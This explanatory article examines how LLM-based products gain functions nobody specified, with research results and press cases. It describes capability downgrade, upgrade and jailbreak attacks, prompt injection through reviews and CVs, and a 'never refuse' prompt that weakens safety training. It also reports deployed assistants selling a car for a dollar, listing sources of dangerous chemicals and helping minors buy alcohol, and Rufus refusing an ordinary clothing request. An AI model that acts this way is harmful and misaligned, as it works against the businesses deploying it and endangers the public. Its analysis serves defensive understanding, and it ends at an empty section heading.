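# Unintended functions and out-of-purpose outputs in products built on language models, and the security problems they cause

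## How a general language model is made into a product

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a contract, write computer code or tell a customer how to return a pair of shoes. An LLM-based product is software that a company sells or deploys for a stated use, such as customer support, and that relies on a language model, usually made by another company, for its main function. The product inherits far more abilities from the model than its developer asked for, and the text it receives while running determines which of them it uses. This causes the unintended functions of these products and much of their security trouble.

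### How a model continues text

A model works on tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave, defines them as small units such as a word or a piece of a word. From a sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If c is the text the model starts from and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the answer, then

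P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

After the words "Your parcel will arrive on", the names of weekdays get a high probability and the word "banana" almost none. If the text contains an earlier remark that the shop delivers only on Fridays, "Friday" becomes the most probable word. Only c has changed, not the model, and most developers do their work by changing c. Because the draw is random, the same input can also produce different answers, so a developer who has seen an instruction work once cannot be sure that it will work every time.

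The context window is all the text that the model reads at once, up to a fixed maximum number of tokens per request. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts part of the history, and the user may not know which part.

A model trained only to continue text might answer a question with more questions, as if continuing a list. Makers therefore train their models further on text in the form of conversations. In OpenAI's format, a conversation is a list of messages, each labeled with its source, which can be OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The application, not the model, sets the label. In 2024, OpenAI renamed the "system" label "developer" (OpenAI 2024). The developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text each time the model runs, are still usually called the "system prompt".

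### What the developer adds

*生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025) is a quality management guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) for people who build systems on models they did not make. It lists the usual components of these systems: the model, the prompt, retrieval, connections to outside services, input and output filters, and the user interface.

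Developers shape the model mainly through the system prompt, which contains instructions on what role to play, what to answer and what to decline. They can also retrain the model on examples from the intended field, but AIST notes that this is hard to do independently with a commercial model whose maker keeps the details private. Writing a system prompt doesn't require access to those details, which is a large part of why the method spread.

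Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model information missing from its training data, such as news of later events or the contents of a company's internal documents. The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and puts them into the context window, where the model can use them.

A language model on its own can only output text, so developers connect it to tools that let the product take actions. The developer lists the tools in the prompt, with a description of each and the syntax for using it. To look up an order, for example, the model outputs a tool call, which is a message addressed to the lookup tool that contains the order number. The surrounding software runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that ends its turn. Some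 tool calls have effects that are hard to undo, and OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples.

An agent is a product in which the model chooses and carries out a series of tool calls to complete a task. AIST describes the agent as turning the user's goal into a plan, then alternating between carrying out a step through an outside service and adjusting the plan based on the result. The developer decides which tools the agent has, but no longer decides the order in which they run or how often.

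An input filter removes text that would disrupt the product's work, and an output filter blocks text that is unsuitable or unnecessary. In AIST's scheme, the input filter also checks what outside tools return, and the output filter also checks what the product sends to them.

The model is only one part of the product. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the specification covers the model's behaviour, while memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies belong to the product around it. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out that systems built on language models have the security weaknesses of ordinary software, as well as new ones that come from the model and its integration.

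### From writing functions to restricting them

In ordinary software, a developer writes each function. The returns page of a web shop, for example, has a field for the order number, code that checks the number's format, and a database query that runs if the format is correct. A visitor who types a request for a poem into the field gets an error message. The page has no code for writing poems, and no input can add it unless the developer has made a mistake.

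A language model can already write a poem before a developer builds a product on it. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the developer's role as shifting from "capability implementer" to "capability restrictor". A traditional developer builds basic functions, combines them into components and then into a finished application, and strictly checks every input. The developer of an LLM-based product starts with the model's existing abilities, uses the prompt to elicit the wanted ones, adds plugins where the model falls short, and restricts the rest.

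AIST reaches a similar view from quality engineering and explains why suppressing unneeded functions is difficult. It is not obvious which input will trigger a particular function in a model, and some inputs trigger functions the product doesn't need. Developers also can't specify permitted inputs exactly, as they can for an order number, because natural language has no such bounds. AIST therefore says that when developers can't suppress an unwanted function, they should at least keep its result out of the product's output.

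Calling every such developer a "restrictor" is a little too strong, because someone has to write the refund program that a support assistant calls, which is ordinary code with ordinary checks. Zhang and colleagues distinguish companies that build independently, as Google did with NotebookLM and Microsoft with Microsoft 365 Copilot, from people who build on platforms such as OpenAI's GPTs or ByteDance's Coze. Independent developers control the logic and the data, and sometimes retrain the model. On a platform, a developer can produce an application from a single description of it.

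When a product is this easy to build, its builder can easily leave out restrictions on what it does. Zhang and colleagues examined the public prompts of 11,176 platform applications and found that 43.41% of them contained no constraint on capabilities. Many people therefore build these products by describing only what they should do. The share may be quite different among established commercial products, because popular applications usually keep their prompts private.

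### A shop's support assistant

The software team at a hypothetical online shop for household goods rents a model from a model maker and builds a support assistant on it. The assistant answers questions about deliveries and returns, reads customer reviews, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to 20 euros. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She asks whether other buyers had the same problem and whether she can get a partial refund.

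The model runs four times to answer this one message. In the first run it calls the order lookup, in the second it searches the reviews, in the third it issues a refund of 15 euros, and in the last it writes the reply that the customer sees. By then the context window holds the following, labelled here as in OpenAI's format.

| Text in the context window | Who wrote it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| General rules, if the model maker inserts any | Model maker | system |
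| System prompt: the assistant's role, its permitted topics, the refund limit | Product developer | developer |
| Descriptions of the three tools | Product developer | developer |
| A passage from the returns policy, found by retrieval | The shop | user, which also serves as a catch-all for data |
| The complaint about the kettle | Customer | user |
| The three tool calls | Model | assistant |
| The order record, with price, date and address | The shop's database | tool |
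| Six reviews of the kettle | Strangers | tool |
| Confirmation of the refund | The shop's payment program | tool |

The model maker trained the model for a wide range of uses and could not know that one of them would involve kettles. The product developer took no part in that training and, as AIST observes, can manage quality only from the adaptation stage onward. The user is the customer, whose aims may differ from the shop's. AIST holds the maker responsible for the training data and the model, and the developer and provider responsible for the components and the system. It says users should not misuse the product, expect too much of it or depend on it. One company can have more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

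The people who wrote the reviews are the fourth party, and AIST's division of duties gives them none. They have accepted no terms for the assistant and may not know it exists, yet their text is in the same context window as the shop's instructions.

OpenAI's specification ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own, so a model should treat a sentence in a review that reads like a command only as information about the review. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully meet the specification. A prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction, against the wishes of the developer or the user.

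The whole context window may not be visible to any one person. The customer normally sees only her own message and the reply. The developer sees more, but may not know about messages the model maker has inserted, and may not receive the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the dangers of products built on language models in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the current edition, from August 2026, lists them in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store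 text), and improper handling of the model's output. For this edition, OWASP checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents and found that they did not always agree. Prompt injection would not make the list if incident counts alone decided it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to block prompt injection, so that few clear cases reach a public database. This explanation is plausible, but the incident counts cannot confirm it.

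### Purpose, restrictions and ability

A product's intended purpose is the use its maker offers it for, as stated in its description, instructions and terms (the law defines the term separately). The shop's assistant is intended to help with deliveries and returns, including small refunds. The underlying model can do much that falls outside this purpose, such as writing a computer program or drafting a tenancy agreement. It also lacks a few abilities that the purpose requires. For example, it cannot locate a parcel without the lookup tool.

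Zhang and colleagues use the term "capability space" for the tasks that a product will complete once the developer's constraints apply to the model. This is distinct from both the product's purpose and the model's abilities. A developer can learn its extent only by testing the product, because the wording of the system prompt does not determine it. If a customer asks the shop's assistant for a computer program, the request is outside the assistant's purpose but within the model's ability, so whether she gets one depends on the restrictions. Restrictions can also be too strict. For example, an input filter that blocks swear words may reject an angry customer's ordinary complaint about a kettle.

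The effect of a restriction also depends on where it is placed. The 20-euro limit in the system prompt is part of c, so it only makes a call for a 200-euro refund improbable. If the refund program itself rejects any sum above 20 euros, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. The shop can use either or both, and the customer may never see the difference in the conversation.

It is often unclear whether a request falls within the product's purpose. For example, a customer who reads little English might ask a shop's assistant to translate the returns policy into Polish. The model can do this and no filter blocks the request, so the customer gets her translation. But nobody at the shop decided that the assistant should translate, and nobody has checked whether it translates the deadline for returns correctly.

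## Functions that nobody specified

The Polish translation of the returns policy is an unspecified function, meaning something the product can do although no one designed, documented or tested it as a feature. Unspecified functions can be useful, and this one may well be if the assistant gets the deadline right. It arguably serves the product's purpose, since it helps a customer return a kettle. A poem about kettles would also be unspecified, but it would not serve that purpose. It would therefore be an out-of-purpose output as well, which is an answer or action outside the product's intended purpose.

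A bug is a departure from what the developer specified. If the refund program paid out 51 euros instead of 15, the developer could identify the rule it broke and correct the code. The assistant's translation breaks no rule, because nobody at the shop wrote one about translation. A hidden feature, such as a test menu that programmers left in a finished product, has an author who knows it is there. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it can occur in any function. The assistant might translate the policy perfectly and then invent a delivery date, even though the shop built it to handle delivery dates.

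Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and larger ones have it, often after an abrupt jump. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Emergence is a difference between models, which is separate from whether a product was meant to have the ability. Every current model can write a poem, so the ability isn't emergent in the shop's assistant, but it is still an unspecified function of that product.

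A system prompt always leaves some behaviour open. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Their example is a travel adviser whose prompt covers its task and tone but not visas, so an answer complies whether or not it mentions them. To measure how models fill such gaps, the researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked the answers of three models. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather. Because models often meet requirements that developers forgot to state,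 the omissions are hard to notice.

### Where unspecified functions come from

Most functions that nobody specified come with the model. In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, a chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, could answer complex programming questions and write new Python code, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*. CX Foundation (2026), a trade site for customer service, describes similar behaviour in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The Information reports that a chatbot on the website of the clothing retailer Gap answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised to Gap. The press reports such cases because someone finds them funny or embarrassing, so they don't show how common the problem is. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They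 tested 199 popular applications, and most completed tasks from many unrelated categories.

The user's own text can also define a new task, since the input often changes which function a generative model performs, as AIST notes. This is difficult to prevent in translation programs, because a model has to process a sentence's meaning to translate it well, and the sentence may be a question or an instruction. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, announced that Google would use its Gemini models to make translations more sensitive to nuance. Users then found that if they added a remark addressed to the model, the service sometimes answered a question in the text instead of translating it. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* calls this a direct consequence of the switch to Gemini. Android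 Authority adds that it seemed to happen only with certain languages and that Google had not commented. Google designed the service to translate, so a list of its functions would not have included answering questions, which it did only when a user's text called for it.

Some products have tools that their developers never chose. AgentBuilder, a platform from the Chinese company Baidu, gave applications a map plugin by default. Zhang and colleagues found 258 applications with this plugin and judged from their names and descriptions that 117 of them (45.35%) had no use for it, including one that offered divorce counselling. The researchers suspect that the developers forgot to remove the plugin, which is likely, though they had no way to ask the developers. The percentage applies only to applications with the map plugin, not to all applications on AgentBuilder.

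A default tool can give an application an ability that its model lacks. OpenAI's GPTs came with web search and the image generator DALL·E already switched on. Zhang and colleagues found that GPTs, even those built for other purposes, were much better at image and weather tasks than applications on the other platforms they examined. On Coze and AgentBuilder, where the base models could not make images, applications outside the image category could not make them either. OpenAI is now withdrawing custom GPTs. Its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for Enterprise customers and recommends plugins as the replacement. These plugins bundle instructions with files and connected apps, so their creators will also have to decide which connections a product needs.

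Tools used together can provide a function that none of them has alone. Suppose the shop extends its order lookup so that customers who have lost their order number can search by date and town. Another tool reads the site's reviews, which show the date of purchase and the reviewer's town. With both tools, the assistant could work out which customer wrote an anonymous complaint, although the shop built neither tool to identify reviewers. Testing each tool on its own would not reveal this.

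Documented cases of such combinations are rare. The closest came after the events of the Chipotle story. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, connected Pepper's programming interface to OpenCode, an open-source coding program that needs a language model to work. Pepper alone could only write code in a chat, but the connection turned the two into a free coding assistant. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed Pepper to prevent this. The case is weaker evidence than the shop example would be, because an outsider combined the parts on purpose.

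### When the model changes beneath the prompt

A product can gain or lose functions even when its developer changes nothing. *AI Assurance*, a 2026 paper on testing company systems, contrasts language models with ordinary software libraries, which keep working the same way for years once a developer has fixed the version. According to the paper, model providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months and sometimes update a model without listing the changes. In the formula for generating text, the developer's part of c then stays the same, but a different model computes P.

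Some platforms switch models automatically. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPTs built on a retired model move to the closest equivalent in the GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 series. In October 2025, Microsoft replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for most agents in Copilot Studio, its tool for building company assistants. Builders could turn on a setting that kept the old model available for 30 days.

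Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how such a change affected a product of their own company, Tursio. The product translates questions about a company's data into database queries. Tursio had tuned its original prompts to GPT-4-32k until every test passed. With the same prompts, the product passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. When a user asked how something had developed "over time", GPT-4-32k had sorted the results by date, though the prompt did not ask for this. GPT-4.1 often left them unsorted because it followed the written instructions more closely and inferred less. Tursio's customers had relied on a function that nobody had specified, and the company learned of it when it disappeared. After the company rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. This is a company's account of its own product, but other developers can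 check for the specific failures it describes.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled comparison. They ran identical prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Meta's Llama 3 and measured how often the outputs met each requirement before and after an update. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Performance on an unstated requirement had a 5.9% chance of dropping by more than 20%, almost twice the chance for a stated one. For example, when prompts did not ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses the term "negative flips" for tasks on which a newer model does worse, and notes that they can occur even when average performance rises. The shop can therefore learn little about its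 own assistant from a provider's announcement that a new model is better overall.

The opposite happened with Google Translate, where a new model added a function. Model makers sometimes warn of such additions. Anthropic advises developers moving to its Claude Opus 5 model to limit the scope of narrow tasks explicitly. It also warns that this model delegates parts of a task to subagents (additional runs of a model, each with its own task) more readily than earlier models. If a developer's prompt never mentioned subagents because the old model rarely used them, the product may now start several at once, and the developer will pay for all of them.

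It can be hard to tell whether an update caused an unintended output. TIME reported that in January 2024 the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore, told a joke and wrote a poem about how useless it was. TweakTown quotes DPD as saying that an error had occurred "after a system update" the day before. DPD did not specify whether the update had changed the model, the prompt or a filter, so the case shows only that the outputs followed some change to the system.

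A model can still influence an agent after it has been replaced. An agent that works over several sessions leaves notes and results that enter the new model's context window. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested this by swapping models partway through such work. In one case, Qwen3.5-4B took over from the larger Qwen3.5-27B and scored about 35 percentage points higher than when it handled every session itself. The smaller model also showed more of its predecessor's working habits, though the experiment does not establish that these habits caused the higher score. A developer who tests a new model only with an empty history may therefore get results that do not apply to agents already in use.

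A simple statistic can help developers notice changes. *RADE* (2026), a paper on safe deployment, compares the outcome that two successive versions of a system choose for the same request:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from a test set, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. If the shop replays 500 stored customer messages and the outcome type changes for 20 of them, D is 4%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so someone has to read the 20 cases. D also misses changes within one type, such as when both versions answer the request for a Polish translation but the newer one gets the deadline wrong.

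### The capability space as a formula

Zhang and colleagues give a formal definition of a product's capability space. M is the base model, C the developer's constraints, A the set of inputs and T the set of permitted tasks. P_M((a, t) | C) is the probability that the product completes task t when it receives input a. The definition then has two conditions:

P_M((a, t) | C) > 0 for a in A and t in T

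P_M((a, t) | C) ⇒ 0 for every a and every t not in T

The product must have some chance of completing each permitted task and no chance of completing any other. For the shop, the permitted tasks T include looking up an order and refunding up to 20 euros, but not writing a computer program.

The condition for permitted tasks is very weak, since an assistant that found the right order once in a thousand attempts would satisfy it but be too unreliable for a shop to use. A system prompt cannot meet the condition for all other tasks, because it only shifts probabilities, and the standard calculation that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Some software discards the least probable tokens before it draws one, which makes certain answers impossible, but no developer can tell in advance which tasks this excludes. The arrow in the formula might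 mean only that the probability approaches zero, although the accompanying text gives a probability of 0. In the researchers' trials, added constraints reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks that applications completed, but did not reliably stop applications from completing them.

A small remaining probability matters because products receive many requests. Suppose that the shop's prompt is good and that an attempt to get a computer program out of the assistant succeeds only 0.5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

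1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. The chance is already 39% after 100 attempts and passes one half at the 139th. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the shop would have to bring the success rate of a single attempt down to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Real attempts are not fully independent. In the extreme case where one wording in 200 always works and the rest never do, a customer who picks a wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.5% chance of success. If 1,000 customers each pick a wording at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. A person who learns from each refusal may also need far fewer attempts than calculated. The figure is therefore more useful for estimating what happens across many users than for predicting any one user's result.

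A more practical definition would require the probability for tasks outside T to stay below a small number ε, rather than at zero. The developer would set ε according to the possible harm and the expected number of requests. Testing can support such a claim, but to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 independent test attempts without a single success. Even then, the result would apply only to requests similar to those in the test, and it would no longer hold once the provider replaced the model.

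If the probability of an unintended action must be exactly zero, the developer must put the restriction outside the model, for example by building a limit into the program that issues refunds. Leaving out a tool has the same effect, because an assistant without a map plugin cannot query the map.

### Can a developer specify such a product in advance?

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that the makers of large models cannot know everything their models will do. They accepted that a model's average error in continuing text falls smoothly and predictably as its maker adds computing power, data and parameters. But any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so the model's success rate on it can shift suddenly while the average error barely changes. The models also accept text on any subject, and some abilities remain unknown until an input calls for them. A company may therefore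 release a product without knowing how it will respond to inputs nobody has tried.

AI Dungeon was a fantasy role-playing game whose developers had retrained GPT-3 for that purpose. With the right inputs, players could still get the game to discuss any topic, because the retraining had not removed GPT-3's general abilities.

Current models follow instructions far better than those of 2022. This weakens the argument where a developer has thought of a task and forbidden it, but it does not help with tasks that nobody has thought of. On testing, AIST's 2025 guideline notes that developers of earlier machine learning systems knew the final use and the possible outputs, such as a fixed set of labels, and could set quality targets for them. Generative models have no such list of possible outputs.

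Developers can write longer prompts, but Yang and colleagues found that adherence to the stated requirements could fall by 19% as their number grew, with smaller models affected most. Requirements can also conflict, as when a prompt asks for answers that are both complete and short. The researchers had more success with a method that states only the requirements a model would otherwise miss. This raised performance by 4.8% on average over their baselines, and the prompts could be considerably shorter. Someone still has to think of the requirements, however, and a model update can change which ones need stating.

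A stronger reply is that developers do not have to know everything a model can do if they control the product's inputs and outputs. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, applications with fixed workflows or strict input and output formats rarely did anything outside their category. Ganguli and colleagues' argument concerns models with open-ended inputs and outputs, and a developer can restrict either one. If a program accepts only "refund", "replacement" or "pass to a colleague" from the model, the product has three possible outcomes, whatever else the model can do.

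A narrow interface limits the kinds of thing a product can do, but it cannot ensure that the product does the right one. Tursio's software expects database operations in a set format, so when GPT-4.5-preview wrote a message in ordinary words instead, the program that reads the output reported an error and nothing else happened. Other mistakes fitted the format. The newer models mistook TIMES_LATE, a column that counts late payments, for a date, and a query built on that reading can look valid.

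Limiting the assistant to three outcomes also removes some of what the shop wanted from a language model. The assistant could no longer produce a poem or a Polish returns policy. It also couldn't answer the first question from the customer with the cracked kettle, which was whether other buyers had the same problem.

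## How users push a product beyond its purpose

An assistant has to accept free text to answer unexpected questions about kettles, so customers can ask it for anything. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three failures that can result. In a capability downgrade, a user makes the product fail at its own task. In a capability upgrade, a user gets it to do tasks that belong to a different product. In a capability jailbreak, the product also does what the model maker trained the model to refuse. A user needs only the ability to send messages to cause any of these failures.

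### Downgrade, upgrade and jailbreak

Suppose a customer scratched her kettle while cleaning it, which the shop's returns policy does not cover. She words her complaint so that the assistant classes the scratch as transport damage and refunds 15 euros. The refund is wrong, but the model's safety training doesn't come into play because refunds are part of the assistant's job, the sum is below the limit, and nothing in the conversation is dangerous. Formally, a downgrade is possible if, for some permitted task, a user can find an input that changes the product's result from the correct r to an incorrect f. The definition assumes that someone is trying to cause the error, so it's an ordinary mistake if the assistant misreads an honest complaint.

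In the researchers' own example, which has higher stakes, a company that holds customers' digital assets uses a language model to check its operators' actions and alert a person when one looks suspicious. An operator who can get the model to classify a theft as compliant can take the assets without triggering an alert.

An upgrade occurs when a customer asks the shop's assistant for a computer program and gets one. Let T₂ be the tasks of another product, such as a coding assistant, and P₁ the probability that the shop's assistant completes a task under its developer's constraints C. An upgrade is possible if there is some input i and some task t in T₂ for which

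P₁((i, t) | C) > 0

This condition is as weak as the one for the capability space. It also covers behaviour the shop may welcome, such as translating the returns policy into Polish, because translation is another product's task.

A jailbreak, in the usual sense, is input that gets a model to produce content its maker trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might get a shop's assistant to write a message that imitates a bank and asks for passwords. The formal definition of a capability jailbreak is much stricter. It applies only when, for every task outside the product's purpose, including harmful ones, some input gets the product to complete it.

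### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues tested the 50 most popular applications on each of four platforms: OpenAI's GPTs, Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe, which connects applications to models from many makers. One AgentBuilder application was no longer available, which left 199. These applications accounted for between 46.59% and 72.76% of the users on their platforms.

To test for upgrades, the researchers assigned each application to one of 20 categories, such as education or news, and sent it tasks from the other categories. Some tasks came from the sample questions that applications show their users. The researchers had GPT-4o write the rest, telling it to go beyond what a given application claimed to do, and chose which to keep. They also asked ten everyday questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. GPT-4o judged whether each answer completed the task. The researchers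 counted an application as affected if it completed tasks from 15 or more categories.

To test jailbreaks, the researchers sent malicious requests in plain words and then reworded them with published techniques. When an application refused, they repeated the test three times and counted the defence as successful only if it refused every time.

| Number of applications that | GPTs | Coze | AgentBuilder | Poe | All four platforms |
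|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| were tested | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 199 |
| answered everyday questions | 50 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 172 |
| did tasks from 15 or more categories | 49 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 144 (72.36%) |
| did a malicious task, plain wording | 0 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 17 (8.54%) |
| did a malicious task, adversarial wording | 46 | 47 | 47 | 38 | 178 (89.45%) |

The paper's text swaps two of these counts, giving 27 upgraded applications on AgentBuilder and 33 on Poe. The total is the same, but the table fits the other results better. On Poe, 16 applications failed the everyday questions, and the researchers found that such applications rarely did anything outside their own category. A count of 33 would therefore mean that almost all of the remaining 34 were upgraded.

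The figure of 144 shows how few limits these applications had, but not how many were dangerous. Many of the tasks from other categories were harmless, such as having a travel application state the number of seasons. The categories are also crude, because each application received only one even when its purpose covered several. One application plays an ancient doctor, for example, and could belong under education or health. If such an application answers questions from both categories, it may be doing what its developer wanted.

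Three volunteers checked 300 of the verdicts GPT-4o gave as the judge and found 283 of them correct (94.33%). Most of the errors were on tasks with images, because the judge could read only text and sometimes counted a description of a picture as the picture itself. The image errors mainly affect one of the 20 categories, so they should change the result only for applications close to the threshold of 15.

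The jailbreak figure of 178 applications needs more caution. The definition requires that a user can get the product to do any task, but the test counted an application after it performed a single malicious task. The figure therefore shows that an attacker could get something harmful out of most of these applications, which is serious, but not that they had lost all their limits. The paper's abstract gives 178 as the number of applications with either failure, but the table contradicts this. Adding up the larger of the two counts on each platform gives a minimum of 181 applications with at least one of the failures.

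In the 17 applications that needed no adversarial wording, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the developers' own prompts had weakened the models' safety training, and they reproduced the effect in applications they built themselves. For example, a prompt that tells the model never to refuse a user can weaken it in this way. A shop might write such an instruction to make its assistant as helpful as possible, without thinking of malicious requests.

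The researchers collected their lists of applications between April and September 2024, and the platforms have since replaced many of the models. Newer models may follow a developer's restrictions more closely, but this does not help if an application's prompt contains none. The study also left out products that companies build for their own staff. Zhang and colleagues argue that these products face similar risks because developers build them in the same way. That is plausible, but a company that controls its own code can add checks that a platform application lacks.

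The downgrade test used six small open models, with 6 to 9 billion parameters, rather than applications. The researchers wrote 2,790 pairs of cases for 28 situations in which a company might use a language model. Each pair contained a case that the model could answer correctly and the same case with misleading material added. In one pair, extra sentences in an unsuitable applicant's CV led the model to recommend him highly. The added material misled Llama-3.1-8B least often, in 668 cases (23.94%), and Mistral-7B most often, in 993 (35.59%).

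These rates do not apply to the shop, whose assistant may use a much larger model and whose refund program has its own checks. In the CV example, the person who writes the misleading text is not the product's user, so the case is closer to prompt injection by a third party. The test shows that a model can fail at a task it has just done correctly without anyone asking it for forbidden content, and safety training against harmful requests gives no protection against such failures.

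### What happened with real products

In late 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, told its ChatGPT-based sales assistant to agree with everything he said. He then got it to agree to sell him a $76,000 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar, according to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*. Selling cars was the assistant's job, so this was a downgrade. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services that use language models, mentions reports from December 2023 that Chevrolet's chatbot would also write Python programs, which is an upgrade. The dealership did not honour the one-dollar deal, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), though whether a company may always refuse is a legal question.

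Rednote, a Chinese social media app, quickly added translation by a language model in early 2025, when many American TikTok users moved to it. Zhang and colleagues report that weak access controls let people use the model for other tasks, and they call this the first real case of such abuse through a social media app. They give neither a number of users nor a statement from Rednote, so the scale of the abuse is unknown. Google Translate later had a similar weakness, in that the text submitted for translation could also contain a request.

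The reports about Chipotle's Pepper contradict each other. CX Foundation based its account on a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket, and wrote in March 2026 that Chipotle had fixed the problem. The same article recommends Docket as a tool for testing customer service agents, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject. Chipotle denied that there had been a problem. Its communications manager, Sally Evans, told the trade magazine CIO that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot write code. CIO published her statement in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), but she did not answer its follow-up questions about what Pepper uses instead.

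Some months later, Gizmodo reported that developer Maksim Soltan had worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with Chipotle's servers. Dezendorf's coding assistant built on that work. The article relies on the developers' accounts and does not mention Chipotle's denial. It says that Pepper runs on Amelia, an automated conversation system from IPSoft. In an earlier statement quoted by the Daily Dot, Chipotle described Pepper as part of its "artificial intelligence suite" and said that customers could ask it their own questions. The statement doesn't settle whether Pepper uses generative AI, because chatbots could answer typed questions long before that technology existed.

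Code that others can run is better evidence than a screenshot. Dezendorf published his project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 824 people had marked it with a star by the time of the article. But they may have done so because they found it funny, and neither article describes an independent test, so the Pepper case remains unproven.

A similar story about McDonald's was probably false. Posts in April 2026 claimed that the company's assistant would correct Python code, but they all showed the same image, and nobody appears to have produced another. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence for the claim and that the images were believed to be fraudulent.

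The evidence about Amazon's Rufus is much better, because several outlets tested it themselves. CIO replicated misuse that users had posted, including requests for a short mathematical program and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reports more mixed results. Rufus explained the differences between two types of computer chip on the first attempt. It began to answer a question about whether the AI bubble would burst but stopped partway, and the outlet's other attempts failed. A reader objected that comparing chips is what a shopping assistant is for. Punto Informatico's *L'assistente AI di Amazon va oltre lo shopping* supports this objection, since Rufus answered the same question in its test and then linked to laptops on sale. Rufus refused a question about the future of the AI industry. It evidently had restrictions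 that worked some of the time.

Fast Company also reports more serious failures. Rufus once refused to help a customer find an ordinary item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. In another case, it described ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. None of these articles quotes Amazon on the misuse. Fast Company writes that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude, but according to Punto Informatico, Amazon had never officially said which model it used. In May 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus with an assistant called Alexa for Shopping. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* quotes an analyst who attributes the change to the overlap between Amazon's two assistants, not to misuse.

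Many of these articles call any off-topic answer a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Punto Informatico doubts that "jailbreak" is the right word for what Rufus did, and it is the wrong word for the recipe and the program. Model makers train their models to write programs, so a user who gets a shopping assistant to write one has bypassed any restrictions the developer set, but not the model's safety training. This reasoning does not apply to the list of dangerous chemicals.

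### How people resell access to models

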